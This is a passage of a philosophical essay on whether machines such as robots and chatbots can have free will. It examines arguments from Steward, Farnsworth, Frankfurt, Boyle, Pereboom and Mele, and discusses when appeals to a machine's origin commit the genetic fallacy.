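Frost has also questioned whether Steward's two-way powers make sense. If acting and refraining are two ways of using one power, that power seems to be a one-way power with a broad description. If they aren't, the agent seems to have two one-way powers. Steward answers in *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020) that we use the power of agency only when we act. She calls it two-way because we may use it or not, even when all the conditions for using it are met. This is a good answer to Frost, but it makes indeterminism part of the definition of a two-way power. Compatibilists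 can accept that definition and deny that agents need such a power.

Some machines are not deterministic. Suppose a delivery robot gives two routes the same score and uses a piece of radium to break the tie. It goes left if its detector picks up a particle in the next second, and right otherwise. If radioactive decay is truly random, nothing determines beforehand which way the robot will go.

In 2012 Steward accepted that radium might have two-way powers, but she later withdrew this. Radium has a general power to emit particles, but nothing about it at a given moment explains why it emits one then. She now thinks the radium merely takes part in an event that happens at a random time. She could likewise say that the emission, rather than the robot, settles which way the robot goes.

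That is plausible, but Steward then has to explain why people are different. Random activity in nerve cells may tip a close human decision too, and something must make the result the person's own doing. She answers that a whole animal can influence its parts. When an animal dances, large numbers of nerve cells must fire in the right combinations. She says this would be an enormous coincidence if the animal were not trying to dance. She doesn't think the influence comes from outside the physical world, since the activity of the animal's parts makes up everything it does. But an engineer could say that thousands of transistors switch in the right combinations because the robot is trying to reach an address. If such organisation makes the dance the animal's own doing, it is unclear why it wouldn't do the same for the robot's journey.

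One can reject determinism without drawing a sharp line between agents and everything else. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) argues that a choice can be physically open without being a matter of luck, if the agent has enough control over which option it takes. It also argues that agency comes in degrees. Someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed a family has less control over the situation than someone who steals it for fun, though both exercise some agency.

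Even if Steward's argument succeeds, it excludes only deterministic machines. The difference would still be superficial if parts that behave partly at random could be arranged to form an agent. It would be radical if an animal influenced its parts in a way that the parts and their arrangement did not fully explain. Steward seems to lean towards the second view, because she suggests that what happens at the higher level may determine how the parts develop. But she describes her account of this influence as only a programme for further work.

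### Organisms that make themselves

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, argues that a robot needs a self before it can determine what it does. His argument against present robots is roughly this:

1. A system has free will only if its goals come from inside it.
2. Only a system that builds and maintains itself has the right kind of boundary between inside and outside.
3. Present robots don't build and maintain themselves.
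4. So present robots don't have free will.

Farnsworth, a biologist, uses the term "Kantian whole" for a system whose parts could not exist without the whole. His main example is a bacterium, but a set of chemical reactions can have the same organisation. Suppose the surroundings supply molecules A and B, which combine to make C, with D as the catalyst. A and C combine to make D, with C as the catalyst. The set makes everything in it, including its catalysts, except the raw materials. If either reaction stops for good, the other will stop too once the molecules it needs have broken down.

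A Mars rover doesn't have this organisation. People gathered its materials, built it and programmed its goals, so Farnsworth considers it a tool, like a very sophisticated hammer. He thinks the rover and its design team together may count as a self-contained system, much as Kenton's thermostat passed the test for agency only when its designers were included.

Farnsworth's other requirements are easier for a machine to meet. A free agent must model itself in its surroundings, predict the results of different responses, and choose a response in view of its goal. He sketches a machine in which one part lists the possible responses, another predicts where each would lead, and a third picks the future that best serves the goal. He thinks computers could do this but a single living cell probably couldn't. So on his account a rover lacks a self, and a bacterium has a self but probably not enough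 computing power.

It is less clear that a system gets goals of its own by making itself. Farnsworth says that evolution gave living things their highest goal, survival and reproduction. A bacterium therefore didn't choose its goal any more than a rover did. He can reply that the bacterium maintains the organisation that contains the goal, while engineers maintain the rover. But a woman whose life depends on a pacemaker, and on the engineers who service it, still has her own goals.

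Self-maintenance also comes in degrees. People have to get vitamin C from food, a tapeworm relies on its host to digest food for it, and a virus needs a cell to copy it. A robot that recharged itself and printed its own spare parts would be more like an organism than the rover is. Farnsworth does not rule out that somebody will build a robot that fully meets his condition. The difference he describes would then be superficial, because ordinary materials in the right arrangement would explain it.

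Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the stronger claim that agency isn't computation at all. They believe there is a sharp break between living and non-living things, and reject the view that life is just more complex information processing. Their main argument is about relevance:

1. To solve a problem, an organism must first pick out what is relevant from a world with endlessly many features.
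2. An algorithm can work only within a frame, a fixed set of symbols and rules that somebody gave it.
3. A second algorithm for choosing the frame would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. So no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what is relevant.

What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings, so nobody could work it out from the surroundings alone. A single-celled paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. Viscosity has little effect on a porpoise, but the way water flows around its body matters a great deal.

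The regress in step 3 stops if a system starts with a frame it didn't choose. The bacterium that Jaeger and colleagues use as an example seems to work this way. It swims towards sugar and away from poison because evolution has given it an automatic response, with very little flexibility and no awareness, and they still count this as picking out what is relevant. A program could get its first frame similarly, by trial and error during training. Software agents also now pick out the relevant details in many tasks that nobody defined for them in advance, so step 2 can't mean that programs are unable to do this in practice.

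Jaeger and colleagues would say that such programs only imitate the ability, because nothing is relevant to a system that has no goals of its own. An organism must keep producing itself or die, while a program faces no such risk. This argument is close to Jonas's view that only a creature with needs can have purposes. If it is right, programs fail because nothing matters to them, not because of the regress of frames.

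Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. But he didn't show that people or bacteria can do what formal systems can't. A program may be as good as an animal at finding what is relevant even if nobody can write down a complete theory of relevance, since the animal doesn't have one either.

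Building an organism is also hard because the parts of a cell produce one another, so none of them can start working until the others are there. In 2010 Craig Venter's team made a bacterium's genome from chemicals but had to put it into an existing cell to get it to work. Building a cell from scratch is still not impossible in principle. Jaeger and colleagues say their account is compatible with the known laws of physics and that the organisation of living things first arose at the origin of life. So even if they are right that more computing power would never turn a computer into an organism, the difference is superficial, because ordinary molecules in the right arrangement are enough to make one.

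### Persons and wantons

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other animals in the structure of their wills. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, Frankfurt's term for a desire that a certain desire be the one that moves one to act.

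Frankfurt defined a person as someone who has second-order volitions, and called a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He compared two addicts, each of whom wants to take the drug and also wants not to. One wants his desire to abstain to win, and when the craving wins he feels that he has acted against his own will. The other is a wanton and doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt thought that all nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons. A wanton may still be very good at working out how to get what it wants.

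The argument against automata is then:

1. An agent has free will only if it can want a certain desire to move it, and can act on that desire.
2. An automaton has no attitude to its own desires.
3. So an automaton doesn't have free will.

This explains why the addict who finds his dealer's new address isn't free, even though he adapts well. It also implies that a chess computer is at best a wanton, since it doesn't evaluate its aim of winning.

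Step 2 is true of a chess computer, but an engineer could add a program that evaluates a machine's aims. Suppose a cleaning robot gives cleaning a score of 6 and recharging a score of 4, so it keeps cleaning until its battery runs out. A second program checks the week's record, finds that this happened on three days, and raises the score for recharging to 7. The robot now recharges in time. The second program determines which aim the robot acts on, although it doesn't steer the robot.

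Farnsworth replies to Frankfurt in this way by counting a system's levels of goals. In his example, a bacterium swims in search of more glucose and has two internal settings, which control when it stops swimming and how long it tumbles afterward. It has one level of goals because it can't change these settings. If it could adjust them according to a plan of its own, it would have two levels. Farnsworth says the extra level needs a little more computing power but nothing of a new kind.

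Two levels of control may not be enough for a second-order volition. A thermostat with a timer that lowers the target temperature at night has two levels, but it has no preference about which target it has. Farnsworth thinks that most or all vertebrates probably have at least two levels, but he bases this on the structure of their brains, which is weak evidence that a frog wants certain desires to determine what it does.

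Defenders of Frankfurt can therefore say that the robot's second program has the right position but not the right attitude. But the same doubt applies to people. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a second-order desire should have any special authority, given that it is only another desire. If it needs a third-order desire to support it, that one will need a fourth. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire. He then needs to explain what identifying with a desire involves, and he can't do that by adding another level. Farnsworth accepts that the series has to stop at a goal the agent didn't choose, in people as well as in robots, and concludes that free will has a finite depth in every agent.

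A creature with one second-order volition differs in kind from a creature with none. But Frankfurt didn't claim that having such a volition requires anything beyond a sufficiently complex mind, so the difference is superficial unless someone shows that no arrangement of parts could identify with a desire.

### Reasons and the whole animal

The cleaning robot got its ability to evaluate its aims as an extra part. The philosopher Matthew Boyle, who draws on Aristotle and Kant, thinks it is a mistake to understand human reason this way. He uses the word "additive" for theories in which people have the same sort of perception and desire as other animals, with the power to reason added on top. He thinks instead that reason transforms the other powers, so a human being perceives and wants things differently from a dog.

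Suppose a woman sees rain on the window and brings in the washing. We can ask her why she did it, and she can answer that it was raining. She can also change her mind if someone tells her that the washing was already wet. She acted for a reason that she took to be a reason. A dog that comes in from the rain has a reason to do so, but as far as we know it doesn't think of it as one. The argument is roughly:

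1. A rational agent acts on what it takes to be reasons.
2. What it perceives and wants can give it such reasons only if reason already shapes how it perceives and wants things.
3. So a rational agent's perception and desire differ in kind from those of other animals.
4. So nobody could turn an automaton into a rational agent just by adding a power to reason.

Boyle supports step 2 by arguing that an additive theory would split a person in two. If a woman's desire for cake were just an animal urge, then as a reasoner she could only observe it from outside, as she might observe someone else's hunger. But when she wants cake, she normally sees something good about eating it, which is already a view she can question.

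At least part of what people perceive and feel doesn't respond to their reasons, so the transformation is incomplete. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. Similarly, a man who knows that a spider is harmless may still be terrified of it.

Child development also casts doubt on step 4. A baby doesn't treat anything as a reason and an adult does, but the change doesn't happen on any single day. A small child pulls her hand away from a hot stove. Later she can explain that she did it because the stove was hot, and later still she can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

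Numbers are a clearer example. Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten, but if someone asks them for three toys, they grab a handful. Over many months, they usually learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", before they understand how counting works in general. After that, every number word they know has a use it didn't have before. So a series of small steps can transform a whole ability.

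Boyle can accept all this, because a gradual series doesn't rule out a difference in kind. But an engineer doesn't have to add a separate reasoning part to a finished machine either. She could train the whole system, so that how it perceives and sets goals changes as it learns to reason. Boyle's argument would exclude one way of building a rational machine and leave others open.

A defender of Boyle might say that upbringing and brain growth explain how a child comes to act for reasons, but not what makes something a reason, since causes explain why an action happens and reasons justify it. If no account of causes could explain justification, the difference would be radical, but the defender would need to argue for that. An account of the voltages in the half-adder doesn't mention correct sums, yet together with the wiring diagram and the code for the digits, it fully explains why the circuit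 gets them right. Ordinary food and upbringing turn babies into rational adults, which is a reason to think the difference is superficial, however large its effects.

### Whether freedom requires consciousness

Steward's agents have some form of subjectivity, and Jaeger and colleagues think that something has to matter to an agent. Many people would add that nothing can matter to a being that isn't conscious. This suggests another argument:

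1. An agent chooses freely only if it matters to the agent which option it takes.
2. Nothing matters to a being that has no feelings or other experiences.
3. Automata have no experiences.
4. So automata don't choose freely.

Whether the first two steps are true depends on what "matters" means. If an outcome matters to a system whenever it helps or hinders one of the system's goals, then winning matters to a chess computer, and step 2 is false. If an outcome matters only to someone who can feel pleased or disappointed about it, step 2 is true, but step 1 then assumes that freedom requires consciousness.

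Sleepwalkers are not a decisive example in support of step 1. They can open doors and even drive cars, and we don't usually blame them for what they do, but they are also bad at noticing and responding to reasons. To find out whether consciousness itself makes the difference, we would need a being with normal control over its actions but no experiences.

List separates free will from consciousness. On his account, a philosophical zombie, which behaves just like a person but has no experiences, would have free will if it had goals, alternatives and control over its actions. He prefers definitions that assume as little as possible, so he doesn't build consciousness into the definition of free will. He admits that the two would be necessarily connected if someone showed that having goals and beliefs requires consciousness. Farnsworth also thinks that free will probably doesn't require consciousness,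 since none of his requirements for it mentions consciousness.

Some researchers, such as Tononi and colleagues (2022), see free will and consciousness as connected, though List says that mainstream philosophy treats them as separate. According to List, work by Astobiza (2024) suggests that the public broadly does not believe that machines have free will.

Such beliefs don't show that freedom requires consciousness, or even that people think it does. People may doubt that present machines have free will because they doubt what the machines can do, not because they think the machines lack experiences.

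Step 3 is well supported for clocks and thermostats, but less so for machines in general, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. If the organisation of the brain fully explains consciousness, a machine with the right organisation could be conscious too, and the difference would be superficial. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that the brain's organisation doesn't fully explain consciousness. He thinks there could have been a zombie, a being physically identical to a living person but without experiences, so the physical facts alone can't explain why the person has them. Dennett denied that the idea of a zombie makes sense.

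If Chalmers is right, people differ radically from anything that lacks consciousness. But his zombie example makes it harder to say why freedom should depend on consciousness. The zombie would weigh the same options as its conscious twin, give the same reasons and make the same choices, and the same physical events would produce its movements. Consciousness would then seem to have no more influence on what people do than Huxley's steam-whistle has on the locomotive.

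## What the genetic fallacy is and when an appeal to origins is sound

Several arguments against machine freedom, such as Farnsworth's argument that a Mars rover is only a tool, rely on where machines come from. Kant likewise compared a will set in motion by earlier causes to a turnspit. Critics often reply that such arguments commit the genetic fallacy, which is to judge a claim or a thing by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. ("Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes.) Origins are often relevant, so anyone who makes the charge has to show that they are irrelevant in this case.

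### How the term arose

Philosophers usually credit the name "genetic fallacy" to a logic textbook that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published in 1934. Mortimer Adler had used a similar phrase in 1926, when he accused Will Durant of committing "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in *The Story of Philosophy*. He meant that Durant had substituted psychology for logic.

In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan reports that Cohen and Nagel described two opposite mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as some early modern writers did in describing how language or government began. The other is to think that the history of a science, an art or an institution can replace an analysis of its structure.

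The philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between how someone discovers a theory and what justifies it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream explains how he got the idea, but chemists accept the structure because of experiments. Reichenbach seems to have had a political motive too. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, and he drew the distinction in a book he wrote in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

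Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that the meaning of the term later widened. Some writers applied it to any confusion of a thing's origin with its nature, whether or not the thing was a belief. Most now apply it only to judgments about beliefs and theories. Textbooks differ on whether it covers arguments for a belief or only arguments against one. Critics who use the charge in the dispute about machines need the wider meaning, because the judgments in that dispute are about robots rather than beliefs.

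### When origins count as evidence

In one of Klement's examples, a politician adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. It would be a mistake to infer that her position is wrong, because her motives are evidence about her, not about gun control. For the same reason, if she had taken the position bravely and lost donations as a result, it would be a mistake to infer that it is right.

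Other arguments from origins are sound. Suppose a woman with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat, two metres away in daylight.

1. She believes that the cat is on the mat.
2. She formed this belief by looking at a nearby object in good light.
3. Beliefs that people form in this way are almost always true.
4. So her belief is probably true.

To turn this argument against a belief, we would have to replace step 3 with the claim that beliefs formed in a certain way are almost always false. Klement thinks such ways of forming beliefs are rare. A teenager might be determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe, or someone might arrange mirrors so that a cat under the mat appears to be on top of it. But most bad ways of forming beliefs are just haphazard. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Klement therefore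 concludes that origins support a belief more reliably than they discredit one.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer to a question. An answer from a method that is right 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent likely to be true. An answer from the toy is still 50 per cent likely to be true, and only a method that is usually wrong would give an answer less likely to be true than that. If we used the toy to guess a stranger's birthday, the date would almost certainly be wrong, but only because any date has about one chance in 365 of being right, and using the toy doesn't lower that chance.

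Learning that a belief has a bad origin can still remove support the belief seemed to have. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a museum is closed today. A friend tells him it is closed, and he raises his estimate to 90 per cent. Then he learns that the friend tossed a coin to decide what to say. He should go back to 10 per cent, although the coin toss is no evidence that the museum is open.

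Klement calls a similar move a genetic counterargument. Someone might argue that a moral theory must be true because its truth best explains why so many people share certain moral intuitions. A critic can answer that upbringing explains the intuitions better. If the critic is right, the argument fails, but the theory may still be true.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), arguing that a belief's origin is irrelevant only when we have some other strong justification for the belief. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this against other countries' bans. The argument was bad because scientists have plenty of independent evidence that smoking is harmful. With a Ouija board, by contrast, people rest their hands on a cup that moves from letter to letter and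 spells out messages, supposedly from the dead. Scientists found that the sitters push the cup with tiny muscle movements that they don't notice. This explanation is a good reason to stop believing in the messages, because there is no independent evidence for them.

*The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) uses an example to show why even a very bad origin proves little by itself. Andy has paranoid schizophrenia, which makes him believe that someone is watching everything he does. We can't infer that nobody is watching him, because people worried about his health may well be doing so. The inference would be valid if we added the premise that every belief caused by this illness is false, but we have no reason to accept that premise.

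Ward therefore gives arguments from origins the more modest role of questioning a premise. Suppose Jason argues that dolphins are fish because every animal in the ocean is a fish, and we learn that he got this premise from teachers who knew nothing about dolphins. His conclusion still follows from the premise, but he now has to find better support for it.

Arguments from origins can also undermine themselves. If we shouldn't trust any belief that we hold only because of our culture or education, then we shouldn't trust that rule either, because people's views about which beliefs to trust also depend on their education. Srinivasan makes this point about one popular principle of knowledge, which philosophers are much more likely to accept if they trained recently at Oxford.

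### From beliefs to things

An appeal to a thing's origin is sound when the property in question depends on that origin, and is a genetic fallacy when it doesn't. A banknote is genuine only if the central bank issued it, so we can conclude that even a perfect copy isn't genuine because a forger printed it. A key opens a lock if it has the right shape, whoever cut it, so it is a genetic fallacy to conclude that a key can't open a door because an amateur cut it. Whether a belief is true likewise depends on its content and the world, not on how someone came to hold it.

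Making a decision in the thin sense, which means evaluating options and selecting one, is like opening a lock in that it doesn't depend on a thing's origin. Suppose lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble an exact copy of a chess computer, including its program. The copy would score the legal moves and play the best one, just as the original does. So it is a genetic fallacy to argue that a chess computer doesn't decide, in this sense, because people built it. It is much harder to say whether being free depends on origin, as being a genuine banknote does.

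A machine's origin can also be evidence of how it works. If we know that an engineer gave a torpedo only two microphones and a rudder, we can infer that it doesn't compare targets. This argument is sound because we learn from the torpedo's history what is inside it. But knowing only that someone built a machine is very little evidence of how it works, because engineers build both thermostats and route planners.

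"It consists of circuits, so it doesn't choose" is an argument about the machine's parts, not its origins. A thing can have circuits without a maker, like the computer that lightning assembled, or a maker without circuits, as a living cell would if biologists assembled it from chemicals. The argument is an example of the fallacy of composition if it relies on the fact that no single circuit chooses, and of the redescription fallacy if it relies on the fact that we can describe everything the machine does in terms of voltages. It is not a genetic fallacy, so the machine's defenders would not answer it by proving that the machine's history is irrelevant.

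The word "programmed" is ambiguous about this difference. "It is programmed, so it doesn't choose" may mean that somebody wrote the machine's instructions, which is a fact about its past, or that the machine is following instructions now, which is a fact about how it works.

### Beliefs that atoms cause

An old argument about free will concludes that we couldn't trust our beliefs because of what causes them. In *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, Karl Popper traced it to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. Epicurus said that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity can't criticise anyone who disagrees, because by his own account the disagreement also happens by necessity.

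This is a weak argument against determinism. A determinist can think that his opponent was bound to make a mistake and still consider it a mistake. He also has a reason to point it out, since the criticism may cause his opponent to change his mind.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave a version that concerns matter rather than necessity. In his essay "When I Am Dead", which appears in the collection *On Being the Right Size*, he argued roughly as follows:

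1. If the motions of atoms in my brain wholly determine my beliefs, I have no reason to suppose that my beliefs are true.
2. One of my beliefs is that my brain consists of atoms.
3. So if the motions of atoms wholly determine my beliefs, I have no reason to suppose that my brain consists of atoms.

Haldane argued that if matter wholly determined his mind, he would have no reason to think his beliefs were true, because they might be "sound chemically" without being sound logically. He compared accepting that matter wholly determines the mind to sawing off the branch he was sitting on, and concluded that it does not.

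That is true, but it doesn't support step 1. Atoms are involved both when a woman sees a cat in daylight and when a fever makes her imagine one. To know whether to trust her belief, we need to know whether this arrangement of atoms usually produces true beliefs. Being produced by atoms no more undermines her belief than being written in ink undermines a mathematical proof. Haldane's argument is partly a genetic fallacy, since he judges beliefs by causes that may have no bearing on their truth. It also resembles the redescription fallacy, because he treats a chemical description of thinking as if it ruled out a logical one.

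In *Miracles* (1947), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis quoted Haldane while arguing against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. Lewis set out a rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it, and argued that naturalism makes every thought the product of such causes. If both claims are true, a naturalist's own arguments prove nothing.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. She thought his argument was a bad way to attack naturalism, though she didn't defend naturalism itself. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) explains that she distinguished irrational causes from non-rational ones. Prejudice is an irrational cause, because we know it tends to produce unreasonable beliefs. A movement in a nerve is non-rational, like most events in nature, and gives us no particular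 reason to doubt a belief it causes.

Anscombe also distinguished the cause of a belief from its grounds. The word "because" can introduce a cause or a ground. In "the road is wet because it rained", the rain caused the wet road. In "it must have rained, because the road is wet", the wet road is our ground for believing that it rained. If a man gives good grounds for his belief, his reasoning is good, and a complete account of what happened in his brain doesn't make it any worse.

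Lewis accepted the criticism of his use of the word "irrational" and rewrote the chapter for a new edition in 1960. He now granted that a belief can have both causes and grounds. But he argued, as Internet Infidels reports, that if naturalism is true, the grounds have nothing to do with why anyone holds the belief, and that the physical process would have produced the same belief without them.

This argument is better but doubtful in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman sees a wet road through her window and concludes that it has rained. If the road had been dry, different light would have reached her eyes, a different process would have followed in her brain, and she wouldn't have drawn that conclusion. So her evidence affected what she believed, although every step had a physical cause. Lewis could reply that the wet road affected her only as a physical object, not as a reason. It is also hard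 to test what a purely logical connection contributes, because we can't remove the connection between "all dogs bark" and "this dog barks" to see what people would then believe.

Anscombe thought the new chapter was a real improvement. In 1981 she wrote that there was still no answer to Lewis's question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with someone's coming to hold it. Lewis was now asking how people manage to reason well, rather than inferring that they can't, so he doesn't commit the genetic fallacy by asking this question.

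Haldane had by then withdrawn his argument in a 1954 article, "I Repent an Error", because computing machines obey the laws of physics and also work according to the laws of logic, as the half-adder does on a small scale.

We can check a calculator's sums without knowing who designed it. Someone could still object that computers follow logic only because logical people designed them. That may explain why computers are reliable, but it doesn't show that only a designer could produce a reliable system. Animals that made too many mistakes about predators tended to die young, so evolution could have made brains reliable about some things without a designer. The computers that persuaded Haldane show only that good reasoning can have physical causes. They don't settle whether a good reasoner with such causes is free.

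### The programmed android

The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that looks and acts exactly like a person. A programmer determines everything it does, thinks and chooses, from moment to moment if necessary. Wolf asked whether we should resent the android if it hurt us, as we might resent a person, or treat it as a mechanic treats a car that won't start. She thought we should treat it like the car. The android may make choices, but only because its programmer makes it choose them, so it is just carrying out someone else's plans.

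Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that someone is operating this android like a remote-controlled submarine, not programming it in the usual sense. We can reasonably resent what it does, but the proper target of our resentment is the operator. But if the android still behaves exactly like a person years after the programmer finished work and stopped having anything to do with it, then whatever makes us hold people responsible seems to apply to it too.

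The objection shows that Wolf's example is mainly about control in the present. It resembles Frankfurt's spider, whose legs move because a boy is pulling strings. We can say the android doesn't control itself without mentioning who built it.

Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi also sets out an argument that does depend on origins. In a shortened form, it is:

1. Only something with original agency is an agent.
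2. Anything that someone designed and programmed has only derived agency, which comes from its maker.
3. Someone has to design and program every machine.
4. So no machine can be an agent.

The example supporting step 2 is Ted, a paranoid survivalist who builds an armed robot to guard his home. It scans people's faces and shoots anyone who isn't on its list of friends. It learns by adding people to the list when it sees Ted talking to them calmly at his door. One day it kills a substitute postman. We would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, but we would lock up Ted. The argument also applies to machines that learn by reward and punishment, since their agency supposedly comes from whoever set up the rewards.

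Ted is certainly to blame, but that doesn't by itself show that his robot made no choice. A man who hires an assassin is to blame too, yet the assassin still chooses to kill. Ted's robot is also a poor test of whether having a maker matters, because it can't do what most people can, such as wonder whether a stranger is harmless or whether killing him would be wrong. We wouldn't blame it for the postman's death even if lightning had assembled it. To find out whether an agent's origin matters in itself, we need an agent with normal human abilities and an unusual history.

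### Plum, Ernie and their makers

The philosopher Derk Pereboom described such an agent, Professor Plum, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. Pereboom told the story in four ways, and the table gives slightly later versions of them.

| Case | Why Plum decides to kill White |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts thinking about it, which makes his reasoning more selfish |
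| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, as he does now |
| 3 | His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes led him to reason this way |

In every case, earlier causes guarantee that Plum will decide to commit the murder, and he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. The murder is in character, he wants to act on the desire that moves him, and he would have held back if he had seen certain reasons to, such as much worse consequences for himself.

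Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame in case 1. He then argues that if Plum doesn't deserve blame in one case, no difference in the next case could make him deserve it there. It follows that Plum doesn't deserve blame even in case 4, which is ordinary life in a deterministic world.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), uses a single story. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its complete present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, knowing it will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about. She never interferes again. Ernie grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled, and thirty years later he does what she planned because he has carefully judged it to be best.

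1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely.
2. As far as freedom is concerned, there is no important difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how any normal zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely.

Mele himself doesn't claim that the argument succeeds. Compatibilists have to reject one of its first two steps.

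Some reject step 1 and say that Ernie is free. Michael McKenna defended this kind of reply to Pereboom in 2008, suggesting that we start with case 4 and work backwards. A compatibilist sees no good reason to deny that an ordinary person in a deterministic world can deserve blame. If the cases don't differ in any important way, it isn't clear that Plum is blameless in case 1 either. We can therefore reason from either end of Pereboom's series of cases, and where we start depends on what we already find plausible.

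This reply is persuasive about Ernie. He learns from experience and resists temptations, and if a storm had happened to arrange the same atoms the same way, he would have lived the same life. The reply is harder to accept about Plum in case 1. Most people would want to excuse a murderer if they learned that scientists had pressed a button to make him kill.

Other compatibilists think there is an important difference between the cases. They may say that Plum isn't free in case 1 because someone else is using him, whereas nobody else intends what an ordinary person does. Pereboom answers by replacing the scientists with a machine that formed by chance. If the machine affected Plum's brain in the same way, he would seem no freer, so the scientists' intentions can't be the whole explanation.

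A better candidate is that the button bypasses Plum's own ability to think about what he values. He already had a character, and the scientists changed how he reasoned without giving him a chance to object. This separates case 1 from ordinary life, but it doesn't separate Ernie's case from ordinary life, because Ernie had no character before Diana made him and so she had nothing to bypass. Compatibilists can therefore deny that Plum is free when the scientists press the button and accept that Ernie is free.

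Plum and Ernie are human beings, and the conclusion of each argument is about everyone in a deterministic world, not just machines. Someone who uses Ernie's story to show that a designed robot can't be free must say the same about people if determinism is true.

### Present structure or the right history

Frankfurt thought that if a man identifies with the desire that moves him, it makes no difference to his freedom how he came to have that desire or to identify with it. He accepted that manipulators could give someone a whole new character, and that this person would then be responsible for acting on it. He argued that circumstances outside our control shape everyone anyway. He made an exception for a victim whose thoughts someone controls from moment to moment, because such a victim has no lasting character of his own. Wolf's android could fall under this exception, but Ernie doesn't.

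Mele had challenged this view in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day because she loves philosophy more than anything else. Beth is just as talented but has many other interests. The dean wants her to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values overnight with copies of Ann's. The next morning Beth works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks about it, is glad to live this way.

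Ann and Beth now have the same desires and the same attitudes to them, so Frankfurt's view implies that they are equally free. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in living by these values but Beth isn't. If he is right, two agents with the same structure can differ in freedom because of their histories, just as two physically identical banknotes can differ in whether they are genuine.

Part of our reaction to Beth's story may be anger at the dean. Frankfurt could agree that the dean did her a terrible wrong and still hold that she acts freely now. To separate this anger from doubt about her freedom, suppose that a stroke had changed Beth's values and nobody had wronged her. Many people would still hesitate to say that her new life was her own. But they might hesitate less if she had lived with the new values for thirty years and had seriously considered giving them up several times. A defender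 of Frankfurt can say that by then she has made the values part of a stable character, while a defender of Mele can say that she now has a better history.

Philosophers who think history matters disagree about what it has to include. Mele mainly wants to rule out certain events, such as someone implanting values in a way that bypasses a person's ability to evaluate them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they argue that a responsible agent must act from a process that responds to reasons and that the agent has made its own. People make such a process their own as they grow up, partly by learning to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame.

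These conditions would apply differently to a robot that left the factory with a complete set of aims. Nobody replaced any earlier values, so the robot might meet a condition that only forbids such interference. It would fail Fischer and Ravizza's condition on its first day, because it hadn't yet made anything its own, but it might meet that condition after several years of living with people who praised and blamed it. Neither condition implies that being built by someone prevents a robot from ever being free.

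Someone who says "people built this robot, so it isn't free" therefore needs to explain why being built matters. The charge of genetic fallacy is useful here because it shows that the argument lacks a premise. It doesn't show that the robot is free, just as Andy's illness doesn't show that nobody is watching him.

The missing premise might be that a free agent must have formed its values through its own experience, and that this robot didn't. With that premise added, the charge of fallacy no longer answers the argument, because the robot's origin bears directly on whether it meets the proposed condition. Anyone who still insists that the origin is irrelevant is assuming that Frankfurt is right about Beth. A defender of the robot who agrees with Frankfurt needs to argue for that view, while one who agrees with Mele needs to find out how the robot came to have its aims.

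## The claim that language models only predict the next word

People who doubt that a chatbot decides anything often say that it only predicts the next word. They may be talking about how engineers trained it, which is an argument from its origin, or about how it works now, which is an argument from its mechanism. The two arguments need different answers.

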